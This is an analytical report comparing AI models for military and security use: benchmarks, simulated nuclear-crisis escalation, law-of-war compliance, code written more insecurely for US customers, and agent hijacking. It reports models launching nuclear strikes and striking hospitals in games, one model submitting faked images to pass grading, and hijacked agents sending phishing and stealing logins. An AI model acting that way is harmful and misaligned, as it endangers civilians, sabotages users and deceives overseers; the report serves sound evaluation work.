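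Its successor caught up with an earlier frontier model within months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the institute's earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest network. A security team that could not get Mythos 5 when it came out in June could download a comparable model in November, but by then Anthropic's approved users had Mythos 5.2.

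The models differ more on long projects than on short questions. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent of the projects, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on about 21 percent each, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Moving from Fable 5.2 to either of the others would cut acceptable work by about half, while moving between the other two would change little.

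The same gap may be hard to notice in everyday use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

The index also shows roughly how much worse an older model does on long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored about 4 percent, a tenth of Fable 5.2's score. Some of that improvement came from better software around the models and larger budgets. In the July round, for example, testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project and its rivals $50, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. An agency that kept an old model but gave it better tools might narrow the gap.

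### Images

Reading images is one of the weakest abilities of current language models, and some do it much better than others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph aren't steaming. More than half of the questions came with an image. The questions cover 136 problems, each in four slightly different versions.

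The top five models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get all four versions in a family right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86 percent on that measure. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers from all 18 models.

| Model | Right on a single try | Whole family right | Whole family right, vision only |
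|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 30.5% |

Fable 5.2 had the highest general score in both Raschka's comparison and Epoch's index, but it came ninth here. A user who lost access to it and moved to GPT-6.2 Astra would probably get more reliable image readings. The size of that advantage is uncertain. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models had failed, and the final panel had three Gemini models, three Claude models and one from OpenAI. The questions may therefore be harder for newer models from Google and Anthropic. Refusals also explain part of Opus 5.5's low score. Because the researchers sought questions that models fail, none of these figures is an estimate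 of how often a model errs in ordinary work.

Four people answered the first question in each family without AI or a calculator. On the questions in the final test, a single person was right 90.8 percent of the time. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision. If that carries over to military imagery, an analyst who loses access to a language model loses less accuracy when examining images unaided than when doing calculations by hand.

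An older comparison supports this. The journalist Katrina Manson reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Those figures are now out of date, and they measure Maven's computer vision, so replacing Claude with ChatGPT would not in itself have changed which vehicles the system flagged. The switch could change what an analyst learns from uploading a photograph, marked-up map or chart and asking about it, which is closer to what Kelly and colleagues tested. Their questions included reading text in pictures, interpreting arrows and comparing positions, but in everyday scenes rather than infrared video or satellite images.

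### Errors in a chain

Suppose a model needs ten steps to turn a batch of intercepted messages into a report on one building, such as translating the messages, picking out names and places, and matching them to older reports. One wrong step spoils the report. If the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it gets all ten right about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10). At 97 percent per step, that falls to about 74 percent (0.97^10), so a two-point difference per step becomes a difference of about 17 points for the whole report. Over 32 steps, the better model would succeed about 72 percent of the time and the weaker one about 38 percent.

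The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. The weaker model would still get 97 percent of its ten-step reports right if its errors all fell on the same few difficult batches, but only 70 percent if no report ever contained two errors. *Humanity's First Exam* offers a rough check on whether errors are unrelated. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four versions of a question right 80.5 percent of the time, and Kelly and colleagues would have expected 77.4 percent if its failures on the four versions were unrelated. So even on very similar questions, its errors were close to independent. The steps in an intelligence report differ more from one another than those questions do, but they share source material, so one garbled message could spoil several of them.

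The multiplication also widens small gaps between models. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points over a whole family.

A failed step matters less in a chain of cybersecurity tasks, because the model can often detect the failure and try again. In the 32-step simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A team that tried both models on a short exercise would have found no difference between them. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a skill it needed at that point or was bad at sustaining a long plan.

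An attacker can see when a program doesn't work, but an intelligence analyst gets no comparable warning, because a summary that attributes a message to the wrong person reads as well as a correct one. If reviewers checked each step and caught half of the errors before the next step began, the ten-step success rates would rise from 90 and 74 percent to about 95 and 86 percent.

### What an average score hides

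GLM-5.2 averages about 71 percent and Mythos Preview about 85 percent across the nine tests on which CAISI compared them. Hardly any user would experience that 14-point gap, because the two models are level on the three mathematics tests and the gap on PortBench is more than twice as large as the average. Adding more easy tests would shrink the average gap without making GLM-5.2 any better at the hard ones.

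Differences in accuracy also look small when averages are near the top of the scale. Opus 5.5 is right on 91.2 percent of single tries and GPT-6.2 Astra on 97.8 percent, which means Opus 5.5 makes four times as many errors.

Rankings also depend on the field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 professional tasks but found it bad at software engineering. The tasks cover cybersecurity, but the paper deliberately left out government work.

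Users may try to make up for a weaker model by asking it the same question again, but this barely helps even the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It was right on 97.8 percent of single tries, and at least one of four tries was right only 97.9 percent of the time, so it repeated nearly all of its mistakes. Asking another company's model is more useful, but different models make some of the same mistakes. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

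Test scores also usually come from models run at full effort. Most current models can use more or less computation to reason before they answer, and a user in a hurry, or an agency with few chips on its own network, may choose less. At low effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's whole-family score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent, a larger drop than the gap between many of the models. Almost all of the loss was in text and symbols, with scores falling 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks and only 3 on vision. Extra computing power could therefore make up for much of a weaker model's disadvantage in calculation, but very little of its disadvantage in reading images.

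Automatic grading can mislead even more. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI judge the freelance projects, the judge ranked the models roughly correctly but rated GPT-5.5's success almost three times too high, according to 新智元. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model. An agency that used one AI to approve another as a replacement could overestimate the replacement in the same way.

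### Which users lose most

A switch probably does the least harm to staff who ask short factual questions or want help with routine text. The models are close on general knowledge, and people can look up an answer they doubt. Military knowledge could be an exception. When researchers altered a model to refuse less, it lost far more accuracy on questions about a transport aircraft than on cybersecurity, so a model that scores well in general science may still answer questions about military equipment or doctrine poorly.

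Written analysis is harder to judge. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own research office, including drafting short articles, and concluded in October that they could not yet replace its staff. Kelly Hong then tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on such work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Writing an intelligence summary is more like this work than like a science quiz. If even the best model's drafts need correcting, a unit that switches models and keeps correcting drafts will mostly notice a change in how much correcting it has to do.

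Security teams that need to prove which flaws are dangerous, or to find every flaw in a large program, lose much more by using a weaker model. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent of the available points and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. A flaw that the weaker model misses stays open until someone else finds it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's progress suggests the loss may last only some months, but attackers can exploit the missed flaws during that time.

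Users who give a model a long task and check only the result are likely to lose the most accuracy with a weaker model. Few armed forces admit to handling targets this way, but the same staff may handle software, logistics plans or large collections of documents this way.

Public tests do not measure the most important quantities for targeting. Outsiders cannot test a model on classified drone video or intercepted messages, and they have no access to the versions that suppliers build for classified networks. They also lack records of what was really at each location a model flagged. They could use public satellite photographs to test which models confuse trucks with launchers under good conditions, but they could not measure how many such mistakes remain after Maven has combined the image with radar and other reports and an analyst has looked at the result. That remaining error rate determines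 whether replacing Claude made anyone less safe.

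## How models differ in the military advice they give

Many military questions have no correct answer to test a model's accuracy against. If a neighbor's troops cross a border, a commander might protest, impose sanctions, move forces or strike back, and experts would disagree about which is best. Two models that read satellite images equally well could recommend different responses. A user who switches models may therefore get different advice even if the replacement makes no more factual errors than the original.

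### How the experiments work

Researchers put a model in a simulated crisis, either as a country's leader or as the leader's adviser. They describe the situation, list possible actions from diplomatic protest to nuclear attack, and ask the model to choose. Some tests stop after one choice. In longer games, a program works out the consequences, and the model chooses again in the new situation. The researchers then score how forceful the choices were, usually without marking any of them right or wrong.

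The method comes from Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which a single model played all eight countries in each 14-day simulation. The models in that study are long out of date, but later researchers have reused its design.

### A nuclear crisis over many turns

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six matches against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 matches and 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

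The players chose from a ladder of 30 actions, which Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). All-out conventional war is 100, a first limited nuclear strike is 450 and a threat to destroy major cities is 850. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

Claude escalated to a high level in most matches. The median of its highest actions was about 850, with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's median was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended matches and 900 in matches with a deadline. The table covers each model's 14 appearances, with a match against itself counted as two.

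| Model | Reached 450 or higher | Reached 850 or higher | Reached 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war (1000). GPT-5.2 chose 950 once and 725 once, and a rule that randomly made some nuclear-level actions more extreme raised both to 1000. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on an online forum, focuses on this rule.

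No model picked any of the eight conciliatory actions, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action they chose was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of actions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the rules gave the models little reason to concede. The player who took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the match. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would look weak and invite further challenges.

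The deadline may not explain all of GPT-5.2's change, because the matches with deadlines also had different scenarios from the open-ended ones. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and the instructions included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". But GPT-5.2 also reached between 450 and 725 in a dispute over mining rights with a 15-turn limit, where its survival was not at stake. In open-ended matches it never went above 450. A deadline probably makes GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but there were too few matches to estimate by how much.

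### One nuclear decision at a time

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions, with no score to win. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about a crisis or war involving a nuclear-armed country. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts and gave each one to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

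The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, an earlier relative of the model Hugging Face fell back on. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share of answers recommending no escalation (58 percent) but also the highest share recommending nuclear use (1.9 percent), so a buyer could judge it cautious or not depending on the measure.

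The same model often gave different advice when asked again. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all matched for 43 percent of the prompts, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and not in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once has an 80 percent chance of not seeing that advice, and a test that runs each prompt once could also miss it.

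The advice also varied by country. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. That may partly reflect real differences in the countries' nuclear policies. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often gave the United States and Britain more escalatory advice than China and Russia. These findings may not conflict, because the earlier test covered escalation and intervention in general, while the nuclear figures exclude conventional attacks. A model could readily recommend American air strikes but rarely recommend American nuclear threats.

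Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt changes the advice. A model advises a country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only that country has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory with no retaliation. The prompt tells the model that its leaders expect to win, and it does not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran nine models 30 times in each of four languages, with the country losing, level or already winning. These are some of the launch rates, in percent:

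| Model | Losing, English | Losing, Japanese | Level, English | Level, Japanese | Winning, English | Winning, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 90 | 93 | 17 | 40 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

The Claude models were much less likely to launch in Japanese, while GPT-5.2 nearly always launched in every language. Other languages sometimes made a launch more likely. Opus never launched from a level position in English but did so 30 percent of the time in Portuguese, and Gemini's launch rate when winning rose from 53 percent in English to 100 percent in French and Portuguese. Allied forces using the same model in their own languages could therefore get different advice.

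Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims. Sonnet launched in 1 of 13 runs when its English reasoning in the winning position included moral terms, and in 11 of 17 when it did not. The study cannot show that the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because a model produces its reasoning and its choice together.

### Civilian targets and the law of war

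The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, so some military advice is clearly wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the 2024 design to an air war among six countries. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played all six countries in 30 simulations of 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

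| Model | Simulations with a strike on civilians | Average number of such strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | about one in six | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | about one in three | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | about two in three | 3.47 |

Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even Llama chose a civilian target only about 1.4 percent of the time. The difference between Llama's average and Gemini's lower one is unlikely to be due to chance, but GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either. All three models struck places with both military and civilian uses, such as railway stations and power plants, about equally often, at 15 to 17 times per simulation.

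Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each kind of strike would kill, based on past attacks. The average for strikes on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The estimates are rough because each comes from only three historical cases, but the rise suggests a single-question test could miss some of the harm in a long planning session.

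In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for plans in 136 situations based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and checked whether each plan complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. Three large open-weight models scored between 76 and 82 percent, and three small ones that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 39 percent. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects these places.

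Three language models scored the plans using checklists from military lawyers. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, also received the two highest scores, and they may have favored plans like their own. Such a bias could explain a gap of a few points near the top, but hardly the gap of more than 35 points between the large and small models.

Shrinking a small model to make it run faster weakened it further. When Li and colleagues stored each of Llama 3.2 3B's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. A unit that loses access to a frontier model and has only a laptop in the field could have to use a model like this.

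Refusing more requests did not make a model's remaining advice more lawful. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude refused 8.1 percent, yet Claude's plans complied with the law more often. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

### Whether the rankings agree

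The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models give more restrained military advice, and on whether models from developers that emphasize safety do, though both seem reasonable to expect.

| Study | What it measured | Most restrained or lawful | Least restrained or lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Appearances reaching 850 or higher | Gemini 3 Flash (29%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (64%) |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use | ERNIE 4.5 (8%) | GLM-4.7 (23%) |
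| Touchent | Nuclear launches when already winning, in English | Claude Opus 4.6 (0%) | GPT-5.2 and three others (100%) |
| Drinkall | Average strikes on civilian targets | Gemini 2.5 (0.90) | Llama 3.1 (3.47) |
| Li and colleagues | Plans that complied with the law of war | Claude Opus 4.6 (92%) | Llama 3.2 3B (31%) |

Greater capability does seem to help with the law of war. Li and colleagues found that most violations happened because a model failed to notice that a legal rule applied, and noticing this depends partly on knowledge and careful reading. Ignorance is less likely to explain Drinkall's results, since the list of actions plainly named the hospital and the refugee camp.

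Willingness to escalate does not consistently rise or fall with capability. In Touchent's losing position, the small Claude Haiku launched 10 percent of the time and the much stronger Claude Opus launched 90 percent of the time. In the level position, Haiku launched 33 percent of the time and Opus never did.

Anthropic lost its Pentagon work over two safety limits, so it is an obvious case for checking whether safety-minded developers make more restrained models. Claude was among the least forceful models in Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions, the most restrained in Touchent's game and the most lawful in Li and colleagues' test. But it was the most consistently aggressive player in Payne's matches. Payne used an older Claude, released in May 2025, and Anthropic may have changed the model's behavior since. The difference may instead come from the test, because Payne had the model play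 a leader trying to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked for advice.

GPT-5.2 allows a cleaner comparison across studies because three of them used it. It was the most passive player in Payne's open-ended matches but launched nearly every time in Touchent's game. These results may be consistent, since the launch decision in Touchent's game always comes in the final round, and Payne found that GPT-5.2 became aggressive when time was short. If so, a single ranking of models by restraint would mislead a buyer whose staff work under deadlines.

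A developer's nationality does not predict restraint either. In Jensen and colleagues' test, GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear options most often and ERNIE least often, though all three are Chinese. The models' ranking also changed with the subject. On arms control, Claude was more reluctant than most to cooperate, and GPT-5.2 was more willing.

More restraint can also lead to worse outcomes. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended matches against other models, which often interpreted its caution as a sign that they could safely escalate. A country that follows overly cautious advice might invite an attack it could have deterred. But even without knowing how much restraint is best, a supplier can object to a model that bombs a refugee camp or launches nuclear weapons in a contest it is already winning.

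### Choosing a model or changing its setup

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict models in national security are premature because users can reduce escalation themselves. They ran the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, ten times for each setup. The original setup averaged 6.37 on their escalation scale, where a peaceful action can score −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60.

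| Change to the setup | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Adding advice from a review of research on escalation | – | 8% |
| Asking the model to balance its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Making the model's output almost free of randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last change also eliminated nuclear attacks, which were already rare. But Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals, so the less aggressive advice may have been worse in other ways. Less randomness could also make a more aggressive model escalate more consistently, since it makes the model's most likely choices even more likely.

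Users can also push a model toward escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. When the instructions framed the dispute around coercion, all eight escalated more, and the overall escalation rate rose from 10.7 to 28.6 percent.

Even small changes of wording can have a large effect on the advice a model gives. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested five models on choices with equal expected payoffs, described either as chances to gain something or as ways to avoid a loss. In a border dispute, the models matched the other side's forces 75 percent of the time when the prompt described losses and 32 percent when it described gains. In a trade dispute, the wording made little difference.

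For some models, the prompt matters as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40 percent of the time in Touchent's winning position, but 93 percent when an added line told it to reason only in English. When told to reason in Japanese, it launched 37 percent of the time with an English prompt and 7 percent with a Japanese one. Changing the language hardly affected GPT-5.2, which launched at least 93 percent of the time in every language and position. Jensen and colleagues also found that adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear recommendations by 8 points but did not significantly change Claude's or Gemini's.

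Users can't assume that a setup that makes one model cautious will also work on a substitute. Nor can a supplier tell from its own tests how restrained its model will be when a customer uses it. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so supplying Claude gave it little control over the setup.

### How closely the tests resemble military use

The choices in these tests are much narrower than real ones. Half of Drinkall's 30 actions were attacks, which may have encouraged models to choose violence. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A planner who asks an open question might also get this more moderate advice.

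Models may also behave differently in a game than they would when advising a real officer. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A real officer might therefore get a refusal instead of a recommendation to launch. In Payne's matches, the instructions told one side's leader to be cautious and the other's to be unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the aggression was role-play. But each model played both leaders, and the differences between models remained.

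The model's choice was final in all of the rankings above. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. An officer would almost certainly reject a suggestion to bomb a hospital, but a nuclear threat listed third among five reasonable options is harder to dismiss. Its effect depends on how much weight officers give to a machine's advice.

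There is also little evidence on whether people would do better in the same tests. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame in which models were sometimes more aggressive than national security experts, but they did not put their own questions to experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared models with American graduate students who had played the same four simulations, though students may not choose as officers would. Without answers from experts or officers for comparison, the tests can suggest that one model is more aggressive than another, but they cannot show whether using either is more dangerous than working unaided.

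The researchers tested public models, but armed forces add their own instructions, documents and software, and sometimes use special versions such as Claude Gov. Jensen and colleagues warn that these military systems may behave differently and need separate testing. The public results are also a poor guide to the Pentagon's switch from Claude. None of the five studies in the rankings table included Grok, one of the models the Pentagon tested as a replacement, and the newest OpenAI model in any of them was GPT-5.4 Pro, from early 2026.

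## Whether substitutes are less aligned or less secure

A model that is accurate and gives sensible advice can still write weaker software for some customers, or follow instructions that an outsider plants in its data. Tests of Chinese coding models provide the strongest evidence that switching could expose a US user to these problems.

### Code for American customers

In May 2026, Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials of four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6 (*What's in America's Code?*, 2026). The models wrote programs such as login systems, added features to existing programs or searched a program for ten planted flaws. For the main comparison, the testers kept the task the same and changed one phrase in the instructions. They described the model either as a helpful assistant that generates code or as one that generates code for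 a US federal agency. They scored the code for flaws an attacker could exploit.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Only Qwen's increase is clearly large. Booz Allen reports 3,389 runs in its technical appendix, but says its testers could score only 1,016 of them because of refusals. Spread evenly across the 27 customer descriptions they used, that would leave seven or eight programs for each model and description. The testers repeated key tests up to 15 times, but Booz Allen gives no margins of error, and DeepSeek's 5 percent could easily be due to chance.

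The 27 descriptions included harmless customers, such as a restaurant and a football fan club, to check whether naming any customer changes the code. They also included a Chinese government agency. But the published percentages only compare code written for the US agency with code written when no customer was named, so they can't show whether Qwen would have written safer code for the Chinese agency.

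The testers also paired requests about China with matching requests about Russia, such as building a tool to detect each country's state hackers. The Chinese models' average refusal rates on the China-related tasks ranged from 8 percent for DeepSeek to 80 percent for MiniMax, while Claude refused 2 percent. The appendix says that every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases", which seems to contradict DeepSeek's 8 percent average.

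MiniMax repeatedly refused to check a US weapons system's code for security flaws. A defense team would notice that at once and know to look elsewhere. In another test, it quoted a rule against military work in its written reasoning but wrote the code anyway, and the code relied on six software packages that don't exist. A team that checked only whether the model had complied would have missed the problem.

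Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, so the results do not support treating every Chinese model as insecure. The article also notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the government. The company's report recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and it promotes the company's own ability to test them. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and it calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. The four Chinese developers did not respond to Fox News's request for comment.

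### A narrower test of the same model

Hirundo, a company that alters AI models to remove unwanted behavior, tested Qwen3-Coder again in October. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that a compact version of the model built the same web service repeatedly, with only the customer's name changed. Users could log in and store a secret. The testers generated 190 apps for each named customer and attacked them with ready-made exploits, counting an app as hackable if at least one attack worked.

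Cyberattacks succeeded against 70 percent of the apps that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder generated for a US defense contractor and 59 percent of those it generated for a Chinese one, according to *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立* (三村, 2026), a Japanese security news report. This made the American customer's apps 19 percent more likely to be hackable. If both percentages are out of 190 apps, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40, and the true gap could be from about 1 to 21 percentage points.

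Hirundo's 19 percent is an increase in the number of hackable apps, while Booz Allen's 130 percent is an increase in the number of flaws, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a much weaker result. Suppose a model writes ten apps for each of two customers. Six of the first customer's apps have one flaw each, and seven of the second's have two each. The number of flaws rises from 6 to 14, or 133 percent, but the number of hackable apps rises by only 17 percent. The studies also used different comparisons. Hirundo compared an American contractor with a Chinese one, while Booz Allen compared an American agency with a baseline that named no customer.

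Hirundo's method is better for judging practical danger because a working attack proves that a flaw matters. But Hirundo used only one small model and one task, so its results may not apply to larger models or other kinds of software. Booz Allen covered more models and tasks.

Even with instructions to write secure code, the model produced apps for the US contractor that were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer. The gaps between customers disappeared after Hirundo altered the model's parameters to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Luria concludes that the weakness was in the parameters and that Hirundo's method fixes it. The result suggests that retraining can help, but it does not show that Alibaba intended the flaws. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in selling the fix.

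Other research partly supports the idea that a customer's identity can affect code. Luria cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2 percent of the time when a request mentioned Tibet and 19 percent of the time otherwise. But *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no systematic link between a user's described demographic background and security flaws in code from two American models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5. GPT-OSS still produced from 34 to 71 flaws depending on the description. If counts can vary that much without a clear pattern, an increase like MiniMax's 20 percent is weak evidence of bias.

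For most users, the general quality of the code probably matters more than the extra risk for Americans. Even among the Chinese contractor's apps, 59 percent were hackable. American models also need checking. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They solved 83 to 95 percent of 200 tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw the task tested for. Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, paid for the study but said it had no influence on the design or conclusions.

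### Hijacked agents

An AI agent can do harm even when its user and its developer both want it to behave well. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the agent will read. An intelligence unit is especially exposed because its adversaries write much of what it reads. A captured document could contain an instruction to send the unit's other files to an outside address.

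In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

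Those results are for models DeepSeek has since replaced. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro but reported only ability and cost. In the center's more recent July assessment of GLM-5.2, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks on each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American closed ones. A user who switched to GLM-5.2 would therefore take on some extra risk, but probably much less than the 2025 DeepSeek figures suggest.

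There is less evidence about Kimi. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for ability and political censorship in late 2025. The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 covered how well it could hack and whether its safeguards would prevent it from doing so. Neither measured how easily an outsider could hijack an agent running on Kimi, which a user would most want to know before letting the model read untrusted email.

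CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not always more secure against hijacking. In the competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. They succeeded against every model at least once, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the most secure models often worked on less secure ones too, but the reverse was uncommon. An attack prepared for a unit's old model may therefore also work on a less secure replacement.

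Users who must switch models quickly may not have a government assessment of the substitute. The Washington research institute CNAS (2026) found that by June the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release. The Kimi K3 assessment came much faster, a week after release, but covered only cybersecurity.

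### Willingness to help with attacks

How readily a model helps with malicious requests is a separate matter. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, even with a jailbreak, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations either.

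This willingness may help an authorized security team, since false refusals can drive defenders away from a model. It becomes dangerous if a dishonest employee uses the model or an intruder takes over the team's account. A supplier should therefore count it as a harm mainly when misuse is likely, and should not assume that every refused user will turn to crime.

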